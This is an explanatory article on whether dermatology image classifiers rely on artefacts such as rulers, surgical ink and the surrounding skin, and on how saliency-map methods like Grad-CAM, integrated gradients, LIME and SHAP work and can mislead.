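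One result suggests that networks do use artefacts. Bissoto and colleagues also ran the experiment on the atlas, which grades its cases by how hard they are to diagnose. Erasing the lesion made almost no difference to the score on the hard cases. The researchers think that the network had not learned the clinical patterns in these cases and was probably relying on artefacts even when the lesion was visible. That is plausible, but two networks can also get equal scores by using different features.

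They also tried adding clinical information. The ISIC images come with maps that mark where five dermoscopic structures appear, including pigment network, streaks and globules. A network given only these maps and the lesion's outline did worse than the networks given only surrounding skin. Adding the maps to the whole photograph as a fourth channel did not improve the score. The maps may have been too limited to help, because they show where a pigment network is but not whether it is atypical, which is what matters for the diagnosis. The network may also have already extracted the same information from the full photograph.

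### What the damaged images still contain

A year later, in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020), the group kept the lesion and removed its surroundings instead. They averaged all the training images pixel by pixel, which gives a blurry version of a typical skin photograph, and replaced everything outside each lesion's outline with the matching part of this average. Every image then had the same surroundings, apart from the area that the lesion covered. They did this to the whole images and to all three damaged versions, then trained and tested new networks. The table gives the AUCs, including those of networks trained on ISIC images and tested on the atlas.

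| What stands in the lesion's place | ISIC, original surroundings | ISIC, averaged surroundings | Atlas, original surroundings | Atlas, averaged surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lesion | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Black silhouette | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.690 |
| Black rectangle | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.672 |
| Large black rectangle | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 | 0.641 |

The top row suggests that most of the diagnostic information is in the lesion. With averaged surroundings, the network still had an AUC of 0.815 on the ISIC images. The original surroundings added about 0.05, so a network trained on ordinary photographs probably uses them somewhat. Part of that gain may come from the lesion, however, because pasting it onto an average background erases the gradual fading of its pigment into the skin, which is a clinical sign.

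With a silhouette on an averaged background, the images differ only in the lesion's outline, yet the AUC was still 0.727. Much of the score in the original "lesion removed" condition could therefore have come from the lesion's shape and size, which doctors use too. Even the large rectangle on an averaged background gave 0.598, although those images differ only in where the rectangle lies and, for the biggest lesions, how far it extends beyond 250 pixels.

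So the way a photographer frames a lesion carries some information about the diagnosis. Bissoto and colleagues confirmed this by looking at which images the networks treated as similar. The networks trained on images with rectangles grouped them largely by the size and position of the lesion. Size is a real clinical sign, but the researchers point out that magnification isn't standardised, so a lesion that fills the picture may be large or just photographed close up.

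The lesion and its surroundings provide overlapping information, so a network that has one gains less from the other, and these scores do not add up to the whole-image score. The score from the surroundings, 0.711, is 58% of the way from chance to the whole-image score of 0.863, and the lesion with averaged surroundings gets 87% of the way. The 58% is therefore not the share of a classifier's performance that comes from the surroundings.

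### The seven suspects

The obvious candidates for the remaining information are artefacts, the things in a picture that are neither skin nor lesion. Bissoto and colleagues went through all 2,594 ISIC images and 872 atlas images by hand and recorded seven kinds: dark corners, hair, the edge of the gel that doctors put under the dermatoscope, gel bubbles, rulers, ink marks and patches stuck to the skin. (Researchers usually count hair as an artefact because it covers the lesion.) Each artefact correlated only modestly with malignancy, less than they had expected.

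A little arithmetic shows how strong a single culprit would have to be. If an artefact appears in a share $a$ of melanomas and a share $b$ of benign lesions, a classifier that uses nothing else has

$$\text{AUC} = 0.5 + \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

Rulers alone could produce a score of 0.711 only if the share of melanoma images containing one were 42 percentage points higher than the share of benign images, for example 52% versus 10%.

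A classifier can combine several weak cues into a stronger one. If five independent cues each multiply the odds of melanoma by 1.3, a picture with all five has 3.7 times the odds of a picture with none. Bissoto and colleagues consider this explanation possible but think it more likely that the useful differences are too subtle for people to see. For example, two clinics may use slightly different lamps, cameras or colour settings, and one of them may treat more melanomas. HAM10000 has this kind of imbalance, since almost all of its MoleMax images show nevi.

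The group also trained networks to detect the seven artefacts, with AUCs from 0.853 for gel bubbles to 0.982 for rulers and patches. The ruler detector still had an AUC of 0.881 with 90% of the picture hidden. Networks can therefore learn artefacts easily, but this does not show that a diagnostic network has learned to detect them. Judging by which whole images it treated as similar, the group's diagnostic network seemed to respond to oval outlines, whether they came from dark corners, ink, gel bubbles or the edge of a large lesion. The group picked these examples by hand, so they are only weak evidence. If the network does respond to such outlines, a list of artefacts as people name them may not match the features it uses.

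*Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger count. Among the 25,331 images of the 2019 ISIC competition, the researchers found dark corners or borders in 9,187, rulers in 3,445 and ink in 621. They drew the ink and dark-corner masks by hand and used a network to draft the ruler and hair masks. Only one image in 41 has ink, so ink can explain little of how a classifier ranks the whole collection, although it may determine the classifier's diagnosis of the images that contain it. The counts are not broken down by diagnosis, so they cannot show which artefacts predict melanoma.

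### Ink, scale bars and the ruler story

The clearest evidence that a classifier uses something outside the lesion comes from a test with surgical ink. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested a network that was already on the European market as a medical device. They gave it images of the same 130 lesions, 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, with and without the purple ink that surgeons use to mark skin. The network mistook 17 nevi for melanoma without ink and 58 with it, so its specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

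Unlike the erasure experiments, this one kept the network and the lesions fixed and changed only the ink, so it shows that the network uses the ink. The AUC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922, because ink raised the scores of nevi and melanomas alike, which moved scores past the threshold but left most of the ranking intact. In a clinic, some lesions have ink beside them and others do not, which would disturb the ranking as well.

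When the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures, specificity rose to 97.2%, higher than for the original unmarked images. Other things around the lesions may also have caused false alarms, although the rise could also be because cropping makes the lesion larger in the frame. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites the ink result as a known hazard but kept images with surgical markings. Every lesion in that study needed removal, so there were no harmless moles on which ink could cause false alarms.

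In 2021, Winkler's group did a similar test with scale bars, the small rulers that some dermatoscopes print on the image. They superimposed six manufacturers' designs on images of the same number of nevi and melanomas. Four designs significantly lowered specificity, so the classifier mistook more nevi for melanomas. None significantly changed sensitivity.

These are controlled versions of the field's most famous story, that a skin-cancer network turned out to be a ruler detector. The story comes from *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page commentary. Three of its five authors had worked on the 2017 Stanford classifier. They wrote that their algorithm appeared more likely to call an image malignant if it contained a ruler, and explained that images with rulers in their data were more often malignant.

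That claim is much weaker than the story, because it describes only a tendency and doesn't establish how far rulers changed the scores. Doctors tend to measure lesions that worry them, so lesions beside rulers probably look worse on average, and a network that ignored rulers would also call more of them malignant. Testing whether the rulers themselves affect the scores requires adding a ruler to a picture or removing one, as Winkler's group later did with scale bars on a different network.

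Later versions of the ruler claim have fewer qualifications. Thomas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning modeling practices to support the principles of AI and ethics*, tell nutrition researchers that the network that had matched board-certified dermatologists classified images with rulers as malignant, and that this flaw would have caused many false negatives. It could have done so if cancers were photographed without rulers, but the more direct result would be false positives on benign lesions photographed with them. The 2018 remark does not settle whether rulers helped the Stanford network in its comparison with dermatologists.

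A newer example is Yesil Science's news item *AI model detects melanoma with high accuracy* (2026), which reports that a pair of combined networks shows a "reliance on image borders". It describes a September 2026 medRxiv preprint by Baran and Karakoyun, who tested the networks on 1,199 ISIC images. According to the news item, the evidence about borders consists of pictures highlighting supposedly influential regions in two benign lesions that the system called cancerous. These were two of the system's 128 errors, which comprised 76 missed melanomas and 52 false alarms. Two such pictures cannot show that the system relies on borders in general, though they may suggest that something near the edge affected those two diagnoses.

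### When the surroundings are real evidence

Attia and Mukherjee (2026), whose *CAMEO* project aims to make classifiers less dependent on the background, state that the healthy skin around a lesion carries no diagnostic information. Bissoto and colleagues (2019) judged it unlikely that the surrounding skin contained anything meaningful, because no medical scoring rule could use it.

The ABCD rule and the seven-point checklist are rules for scoring lesions, but dermatologists consider much more than the lesion. Heavily sun-damaged skin makes an actinic keratosis or a squamous cell carcinoma more likely. The ridged skin of a palm or sole identifies the body site, which changes both the likely diagnoses and the signs to look for. Wrinkles suggest the patient's age. Neighbouring moles make the "ugly duckling" assessment possible. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas* lists the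 narrow margin of skin in its photographs as a limitation because it made sun damage and other pigmented lesions hard to assess. By 2020, Bissoto and colleagues had also accepted that the surrounding skin might provide legitimate context, and gave this as a reason to keep the background.

Sun damage predicts cancer because sunlight both damages skin and causes cancers, so the link should hold in any clinic. A ruler in the image predicts cancer only because a doctor was already suspicious enough to measure the lesion, and the link disappears in a clinic that measures every mole. A classifier that relies on the ruler is therefore partly reproducing the judgement of the doctor it is supposed to help.

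In the table, the networks trained on whole ISIC images lost some accuracy on the atlas, as one would expect with a new source. The network given only the frame of skin lost none, scoring 0.711 on ISIC images and 0.715 on the atlas. This is surprising, because a shortcut peculiar to one clinic's camera should have failed on the atlas. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the two collections may share the same biases, which is possible because dermatologists everywhere have similar instruments and habits. Real information in the skin would produce the same result, and so would the size and position of the rectangle, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

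Even legitimate context can cause harm if a classifier gives it too much weight. Melanoma is rare on the smooth skin of a 25-year-old, and a network that has learned this may give a melanoma there a low score even if it looks alarming. Doctors can make the same mistake, but they can also ask how long the mole has been there.

### Taking the shortcuts out

The simplest remedy is to remove the suspect pixels. Cropping worked well against ink, but it works less well against hair, bubbles and rulers that lie across the lesion. It also removes signs of sun damage along with the artefacts. Averaging the pixels around the lesion has the same drawback, and in the 2020 experiments it lowered the AUC on the atlas from 0.835 to 0.771. This drop is hard to interpret, because a network that stops using a shortcut should do worse on any test where the shortcut still works.

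Bissoto and colleagues therefore built trap sets. They divided the images so that each of the seven artefacts was associated with malignant or benign lesions more strongly than usual in the training set, and had the opposite association in the test set. A network that depends on artefacts will do badly on such a test, while one that uses the lesion should be largely unaffected. An ordinary Inception v4 network had an AUC of 0.526, and a smaller network, ResNet18, had 0.447, which is worse than chance. This is direct evidence that networks use artefacts when these are predictive enough, but it does not show how much they use them in ordinary collections, where the correlations are modest.

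The group then tried to train the dependence away with a method called Learning Not to Learn. It splits the network into a shared part that computes features, a part that diagnoses the lesion from those features, and one small detector for each artefact. The detectors learn to find rulers, ink and so on in the shared features. The shared part learns to help the diagnosis and to hinder the detectors, because training reverses the sign of their contribution:

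$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{diagnosis}} - 0.3\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{artefacts}}\right).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the shared part only. If the method works, the features can be used for diagnosis but not for detecting rulers.

The method helped only a little. On the trap test, ResNet18 improved from 0.447 to 0.514, still about chance, and averaging the surroundings did better at 0.624. More encouragingly, the same network's AUC rose from 0.722 to 0.760 on the atlas's dermoscopic images and from 0.658 to 0.682 on its clinical photographs. More training images, deeper detectors and a different split of the network brought no further improvement. The method also needs someone to label each artefact beforehand, so it cannot correct for a difference between cameras that nobody has noticed.

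*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to patients' sex and age. It used training sets with exact proportions of men and women to compare ordinary training with two alternatives, one that discourages features predictive of sex and one that makes the network predict sex as an extra task. Both alternatives narrowed or closed the performance gap between the sexes when the training set was balanced or mostly female, but when it was mostly male, the networks still did better on men. For age, the networks did best on younger patients whatever the mix of ages in training, which suggests that a shortage of older patients was not the only cause.

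Attia and Mukherjee instead kept each lesion and repainted the skin around it in synthetic tones, from very light to deep brown, so that the background no longer predicted the label. They trained one network on 1,548 ordinary images from HAM10000, half of them melanomas, and another on the same images plus a repainted copy of each. They then placed 150 test lesions on six synthetic skin tones. The network trained only on ordinary images changed its diagnosis in 19.8% of these cases, and the network also trained on repainted copies did so in 5.4%. On ordinary test images, their accuracies were 84.8% and 83.6% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

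The first of those figures, 19.8%, suggests that an ordinary network uses the surrounding skin, but it may overstate how much, because the software that separated lesion from background performed poorly. On average, the area it marked as lesion and the area dermatologists had outlined shared only 42% of their combined extent. Some "background" changes must therefore have covered parts of lesions, and the ordinary network had not been trained on such composites, whereas the other network had.

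Random backgrounds that did not imitate skin worked as well as realistic skin tones, with 81.6% and 81.0% accuracy on repainted test images. An earlier version of the method filled the background with a single flat colour, and that network scored 78.7% on ordinary images but only 56.4% on repainted ones. Attia and Mukherjee conclude that the network had learned to use the flat colour as a new shortcut.

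The results were less favourable on real photographs. On 100 ISIC images of darker skin, half of them melanomas, the ordinary network classified 64% correctly and the network trained with repainted images 66%. A third network, trained without repainting on all 6,998 available training images, classified 82% correctly.

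## What does a saliency map compute, and what has it shown about skin lesions?

Winkler's group could test ink and scale bars because they already suspected them. Attribution methods can be used without suspecting a particular feature. They score each part of an image by how much it contributed to the network's output, and the resulting saliency map highlights the influential regions. The main methods calculate these scores in quite different ways, so two maps of the same lesion and network can disagree without either containing a mistake.

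### Gradients

The simplest saliency map comes from the same calculus as training, but with the weights fixed and the pixels free to vary. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ the value

$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left|\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_{ijc}}\right|,$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for diagnosis $k$ and $c$ runs over red, green and blue. A bright pixel is one where a small change would move the logit a lot. The formula drops the sign, so the map does not show whether darkening that pixel would make melanoma more or less likely. The calculation takes a single backward pass through the network, but *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) warns that the maps tend to be noisy.

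A pixel can also have a gradient of zero even when it contributes a lot to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example that can be adapted to skin lesions. Suppose the melanoma logit depends only on $x$, the strength of blue in a patch. The logit rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. In a lesion with $x = 2$, the blue has raised the logit by 1, but making the patch slightly more or less blue would not change the logit. The gradient is therefore zero, and the patch is dark on the map.

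Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral image, the baseline $x'$, to the photograph $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da.$$

In practice, the computer fades the photograph in from a black image in 20 to 300 steps, averages each pixel's gradient over the steps, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the total change of 2 gives the blue its full point. For a whole image, the attributions add up to the difference between the logit for the photograph and the logit for the black image. Integrated gradients therefore measure how much each pixel contributed to that difference, which the plain gradient does not.

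An integrated-gradients map depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is almost zero for a nearly black pixel, so that pixel gets almost no credit whatever its effect on the network. This is a problem for melanoma, where the darkest areas may be the most suspicious. A white baseline would give a different map for the same network. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the path and the class of methods in advance.

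### Grad-CAM

Most of the maps in the skin studies below come from Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) or its variants. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which respond to larger and more meaningful patterns. Each feature map $A^j$ gets a weight, the average gradient of the logit over the map's $Z$ cells:

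$$\alpha_j^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial A^j_{uv}}.$$

The weight is positive if a stronger response in that feature map would raise the logit. The saliency map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j \alpha_j^k A^j\Big).$$

It answers the question of which regions contain patterns that raise the score for diagnosis $k$.

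In a small example, one two-by-two feature map has the value 4 at top left and zeros elsewhere, and another has 2 at bottom right and zeros elsewhere. Their weights for melanoma are 0.5 and −1, respectively. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 = 2 at top left, −1 × 2 = −2 at bottom right, and zero elsewhere. Setting negative values to zero leaves only the 2, so the finished map is bright only at top left.

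If this network ends as Inception v3 does, by averaging each feature map and taking a weighted sum of the averages, then the cells of its Grad-CAM map, before negative values are removed, add up exactly to the logit minus its constant term. Here the sum is zero, because the pattern at bottom right fully cancels the pattern at top left. The melanoma logit is the same as if the network had detected neither pattern, yet the final map shows only the evidence for melanoma. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the picture, such as a cat beside a dog. But a skin lesion is usually alone in its photograph, and a doctor might well want to know which part of it looked benign.

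The maps are also coarse. Inception v3's last feature maps have eight by eight cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of about 37 by 37 pixels. Software blurs these blocks into the red and blue clouds seen in published figures. The frame of skin in Bissoto's harshest erasure experiment was about 25 pixels wide, narrower than one block.

### Hiding parts of the image

Another family of methods alters the photograph and records how the score changes. In occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, a grey square slides over the image and the computer records the probability of the correct class at each position. One of their pictures shows a dog with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the network's answer changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball".

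Occlusion resembles the erasure experiments but keeps the same trained network throughout, so a fall in the score is evidence that this network uses something in the hidden region. The grey square may also cause the fall, because the network has probably never processed a lesion with one on it. Occlusion also fails when two regions carry the same information. Suppose a blue-whitish veil appears in two patches, and the melanoma logit is 3 if either is visible and 0 if neither is. Hiding one patch at a time leaves the logit at 3, so both patches appear irrelevant.

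LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides many regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The computer greys out random sets of them, runs the network on each altered copy, and fits a simple formula to the scores:

$$g(s) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if superpixel $i$ is visible and 0 if it is grey. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The number $\phi_i$ estimates how much superpixel $i$ adds to the score, on average, in photographs resembling this one. In 2016 a single explanation of an Inception network took about ten minutes.

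A LIME explanation depends on how the software divides the image into regions, called superpixels. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which uses a skin lesion as one of its examples, reports that automatic superpixels can mislead when the image is noisy or something partly covers the object. Its tool lets users draw the regions by hand. Hair across a mole can cause this problem, and so can a melanoma whose edge fades into the skin, because the software has no sharp boundary to find.

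SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses the same kind of formula but takes its $\phi_i$ from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) define a region's share as the change in the output when that region is revealed, averaged over every order in which the regions could be revealed. In the example of the two veil patches, whichever patch is revealed first adds 3 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1.5, which is more sensible than the zeros from occlusion. With 50 regions there are about $10^{15}$ possible combinations, so programs estimate the shares from a sample of them.

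Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the shares add up to the output. But the shares still depend on what someone chooses to replace a hidden region with, such as an average colour or pieces of other photographs. Integrated gradients also produces shares that add up, but they can differ from SHAP's. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two measurements, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole increase to the first measurement, while SHAP divides it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

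### Rulers are easier than colours

All these methods assign importance to locations in an image, so they work best for features confined to one area. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a network that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole photograph, so no single patch accounts for the label. A slight colour cast from one clinic's lamp would be just as hard to find on a map of a skin lesion, and Bissoto and colleagues thought this sort of difference most likely to explain their results. Asymmetry is difficult to map because it is a relation between two halves of a lesion.

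A saliency map is easiest to interpret when it highlights an ink mark or a ruler, because these lie beside the lesion, anyone can recognise them, and a highlight there can hardly refer to a clinical sign. Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, accept that a highlight on the lesion does not prove that the network has learned anything clinically meaningful, but suggest that a highlight on a clearly irrelevant region could warn a doctor to ignore the prediction. A highlight on a ruler is a good reason to remove the ruler from the image and run the network again. A map with no such highlight is weaker evidence about whether the network used the ruler, because a thin ruler may fill only a small part of a Grad-CAM cell.

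Colour, texture and clinical signs overlap inside a lesion. A bright patch on a saliency map over a blue-whitish veil may therefore reflect the veil's blue colour, its haze, its edge or a few dark dots within it.

### Sun damage around actinic keratoses

A saliency map describes one photograph, so finding a general tendency means averaging over many maps. The best-known example concerns pigmented actinic keratoses, and it is also a rare case in which people learned something from a saliency map. Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*) knew from earlier work that networks recognised these lesions much better than experts did, and they wanted to know why.

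They fine-tuned a ResNet34, a convolutional network with 34 layers, on HAM10000 and made a Grad-CAM map for every image. Using hand-drawn outlines of the lesions, they divided the average highlight per pixel in the background by the average in the lesion. The ratio was 0.48 when the network predicted actinic keratosis (a class that also includes early carcinomas confined to the outer skin) and 0.32 for the other diagnoses. The maps for actinic keratosis therefore still highlighted the lesion about twice as strongly as the background, but they highlighted the background relatively more than the maps for other diagnoses did.

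The researchers interpreted this as sun damage, which is always present in the skin around actinic keratoses but not always around other lesions. They suspected that people concentrate on the lesion and miss this clue.

To test the idea, they invited 650 fourth-year medical students in Vienna, of whom 189 took part and answered more than half the questions. The students heard a 30-minute introduction to dermoscopy and diagnosed 25 images, six of which showed actinic keratoses. The lecturer then told them about the sun-damaged skin around actinic keratoses, and they took the same test again. Correct diagnoses of actinic keratosis rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and correct diagnoses overall rose from 55.2% to 59.1%.

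In their blog post *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler write that the clue improved the students' accuracy for pigmented lesions generally, not only for actinic keratoses. The students' scores give little support to this claim. Accuracy rose by 14.8 percentage points on the actinic keratoses, which were six of the 25 images. That alone raises the overall score by about 3.6 points, nearly all of the 3.9-point rise, so accuracy on the other 19 images hardly changed.

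On average, the students did not get more of the other lesions wrong, as they should have if they had chosen "actinic keratosis" more often simply because the lecturer had just mentioned it. The clue therefore probably helped them distinguish actinic keratoses from other lesions. Practice might explain some of the gain, however, because the study describes no control group that repeated the test without the clue.

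The experiment shows that sun damage is useful to students, but it is less certain that the network uses the same clue. The map located part of the network's evidence in the surrounding skin, and the researchers used their knowledge of the disease to explain this as sun damage. The background could also have contained traces of a particular camera or clinic. Coarse Grad-CAM cells also extend past a lesion's edge, so differences in size or outline between diagnoses might account for part of the gap between 0.48 and 0.32.

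### Do the highlights match clinical signs?

If a network relied on the signs that dermatologists score, one might expect its saliency maps to highlight them. Nunnari, Kadir and Sonntag (2021), in *On the overlap between Grad-CAM saliency maps and explainable visual features*, measured this overlap on 1,963 images of melanomas and nevi, using ISIC's maps of five dermoscopic structures. They made Grad-CAM maps with two networks, converted each into a black-and-white mask, and divided the area shared by the mask and the marked structures by their combined area, so a perfect match would score 1.

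The average was 0.13 for the VGG16 network and 0.14 for ResNet50, even at the brightness thresholds that gave the best results. The average for pigment network alone was about the same, while streaks averaged 0.06 and 0.04. The best programs trained specifically to outline these structures reached about 0.31 in a 2018 competition, so the task is hard even with that training.

The networks may have used the structures despite the low overlap. ResNet50's maps had only eight by eight cells. If streaks fill a fifth of each cell they cross, a map that highlights exactly the right cells will score 0.2. But resolution can't fully explain the low overlap, because VGG16's maps had 24 by 24 cells and overlapped no better.

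Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues evaluated saliency maps by dermatologists' judgement instead of pixel counts. They chose 100 dermoscopic images that their network had correctly classified as melanoma and mapped each with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Eigen-CAM and LIME. Grad-CAM++ changes how Grad-CAM weights the feature maps, and Score-CAM finds the weights by running the network on masked copies of the image. Eigen-CAM shows the main pattern the feature maps share.

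Two dermatologists graded each lesion from 0 to 2 for asymmetry, border irregularity and variety of colour. They then graded the maps without knowing which method had produced them. They judged how asymmetric each map was and how much of the lesion's border it highlighted. For colour, they directly judged how well the map's bright areas matched the lesion's most abnormal colours. Each dermatologist then ranked the five methods with their names revealed.

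| Method | Full agreement | Full or partial agreement | Ranks from the two dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.0% | 93.6% | 1 and 2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 36.6% | 88.0% | 2 and 1 |
| LIME | 35.6% | 89.8% | 5 and 4 |
| Eigen-CAM | 32.0% | 86.4% | 4 and 5 |
| Score-CAM | 30.2% | 84.6% | 3 and 3 |

Grad-CAM did best, but its rate of full agreement was only 40.0%. That figure is more informative than its 93.6% for at least partial agreement, because partial agreement on asymmetry and border means grades that differ by one on a three-point scale. Two people who picked grades at random would be within one of each other 78% of the time and would agree fully 33% of the time. A map that always earned the middle grade, 1, would always agree at least partially.

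Some of the agreement also has nothing to do with the diagnosis. LIME had the highest rate of full agreement on asymmetry, 57.5%, and Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues think this is because its patchwork of superpixels almost always looks asymmetric, as melanomas do. Eigen-CAM tended to highlight a rectangle covering the whole lesion, which included the abnormal colours. It still reached 86.4% agreement, although its formula does not include the diagnosis and would produce the same map for "melanoma" and "nevus".

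Saliency maps are best suited to discovering that a network relies on something outside the lesion, such as a ruler. The study had little chance of discovering this, because software had isolated the lesions and removed most of the background before classification. All 100 diagnoses were also correct, so the study can't show whether a map looks different when the network is wrong.

### Can the shape of a map reveal an error?

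Nunnari and colleagues compared saliency maps for correct and incorrect diagnoses. With VGG16, the overlap between the map and the marked structures averaged 0.135 for melanomas that the network recognised and 0.086 for those it missed. They suggest that a doctor who is told "melanoma" and finds the highlights in odd places could suspect a mistake. The melanoma comparison doesn't test this, because the network had called the missed melanomas something else, and each map showed the evidence for that other diagnosis. For nevi, the overlap was slightly higher when VGG16 was wrong (0.143) than when it was right (0.134). With ResNet50, neither difference was statistically significant.

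Fernandez, Guzmán-Ponce and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry in Explainable AI*, dispensed with marked structures and measured the shape of the map itself. They trained five networks on a nine-class set of 2,357 ISIC images and made maps for the fifth of the images held back for testing, using Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, a relative that combines several layers. One of their five measures was entropy,

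$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is pixel $i$'s share of the total highlight. A map with everything in one of four cells has an entropy of 0, and a map spread evenly over the four has 1.39. The other measures captured how unequally the highlight was distributed, how much it varied, how symmetric it was around its centre, and how compact.

For the two transformer-based networks, maps were more concentrated for correct predictions than for incorrect ones (p < 0.001). The differences were weaker and less consistent for the three convolutional networks. Five networks, two kinds of map and five measures make 50 comparisons, so two or three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone, but the transformer results are too strong to be explained by chance.

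Fernandez and colleagues propose that a clinic could use these measures to flag doubtful predictions, but they did not test an error detector. A statistically significant difference can be too small to be useful. Their best network, Swin-Tiny, got about 368 test images right and 103 wrong. With those counts, a measure that separates right from wrong answers with an AUC of only about 0.61 would reach p < 0.001. In the one lesion they illustrate, a nevus, the pattern is reversed. The two networks that misclassified it had highlights concentrated in the centre, and the three that got it right had highlights in several separate areas.

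The shape of a map may also depend on the kind of lesion. If vascular lesions are easy to diagnose and happen to produce compact maps, compactness will correlate with correct answers even if it is uninformative about any particular prediction. A clinic also already has a warning sign that is easier to obtain, the network's probability for its first choice. The study does not report whether the map's shape would catch any errors that a low probability would miss.

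## Why can a saliency map look right and still mislead?

A saliency map can highlight a melanoma even if the network did not diagnose it from clinical signs. The map may hardly depend on what the network learned, or it may cover the lesion only because lesions are large and central in the image. Even a map that correctly locates the network's evidence does not show whether that evidence was a clinical sign or something else in the same place.

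### Maps that barely depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test of whether a map depends on the network at all. They made a map with a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and made the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so the two maps should look very different. They did this to an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, randomising its weights in 17 steps from the last layers to the first.

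In a second test, a new network was trained on the same images with their labels shuffled. Such a network can memorise its training images but does no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It calculates gradients, setting negative values to zero at each layer on the way back to the pixels, which makes the maps crisp and attractive. Those maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

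With integrated gradients, a bird in the photograph remained recognisable on the map after several rounds of randomisation, although the positive and negative attributions were scrambled almost at once. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the shapes in the photograph show through even when the gradients are random. Someone who looks only at the map's brightness could mistake it for a real explanation.

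The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions and involves no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues show how this can happen in a network with a single three-by-three filter, whose score $s$ is the sum of all the filter's positive responses. The gradient for one pixel is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,l} a_{kl}\,w_{kl},$$

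where $w_{kl}$ is the weight that falls on the pixel when the filter is centred $k$ rows and $l$ columns away, and $a_{kl}$ is 1 if the filter's response there is positive and 0 otherwise. On even skin, the response is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same value. At the edge of a mole, some of the nine responses are positive and others are not, so the value changes. The outline of the mole therefore appears on the map even if the weights are random.

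*Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (Young, Booth and colleagues, 2019) points out that a saliency map that traces edges is particularly misleading for skin lesions, because an irregular border is a sign of melanoma. If the map traces a ragged edge, it looks as if the network has assessed the border, the B of the ABCD rule, but an edge detector would trace the same edge.

### Does failing the test disqualify a method?

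Later work showed that the randomisation test is less decisive than it seems. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that most of the test images contain one centred object. An untrained network may respond to that object because nothing else is there, and the trained network should respond to it too, in which case correct maps of the two networks would look alike.

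To test whether the fault lay in the method or in the layout of the pictures, one study put two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. It highlighted the espresso with the trained network and both pictures with an untrained one. A dermoscopic photograph, with one lesion in the middle of plain skin, is much closer to the pictures in the original test. If its saliency map changes little when the network's weights are randomised, the reason may therefore be the photograph's layout and not a fault in the method.

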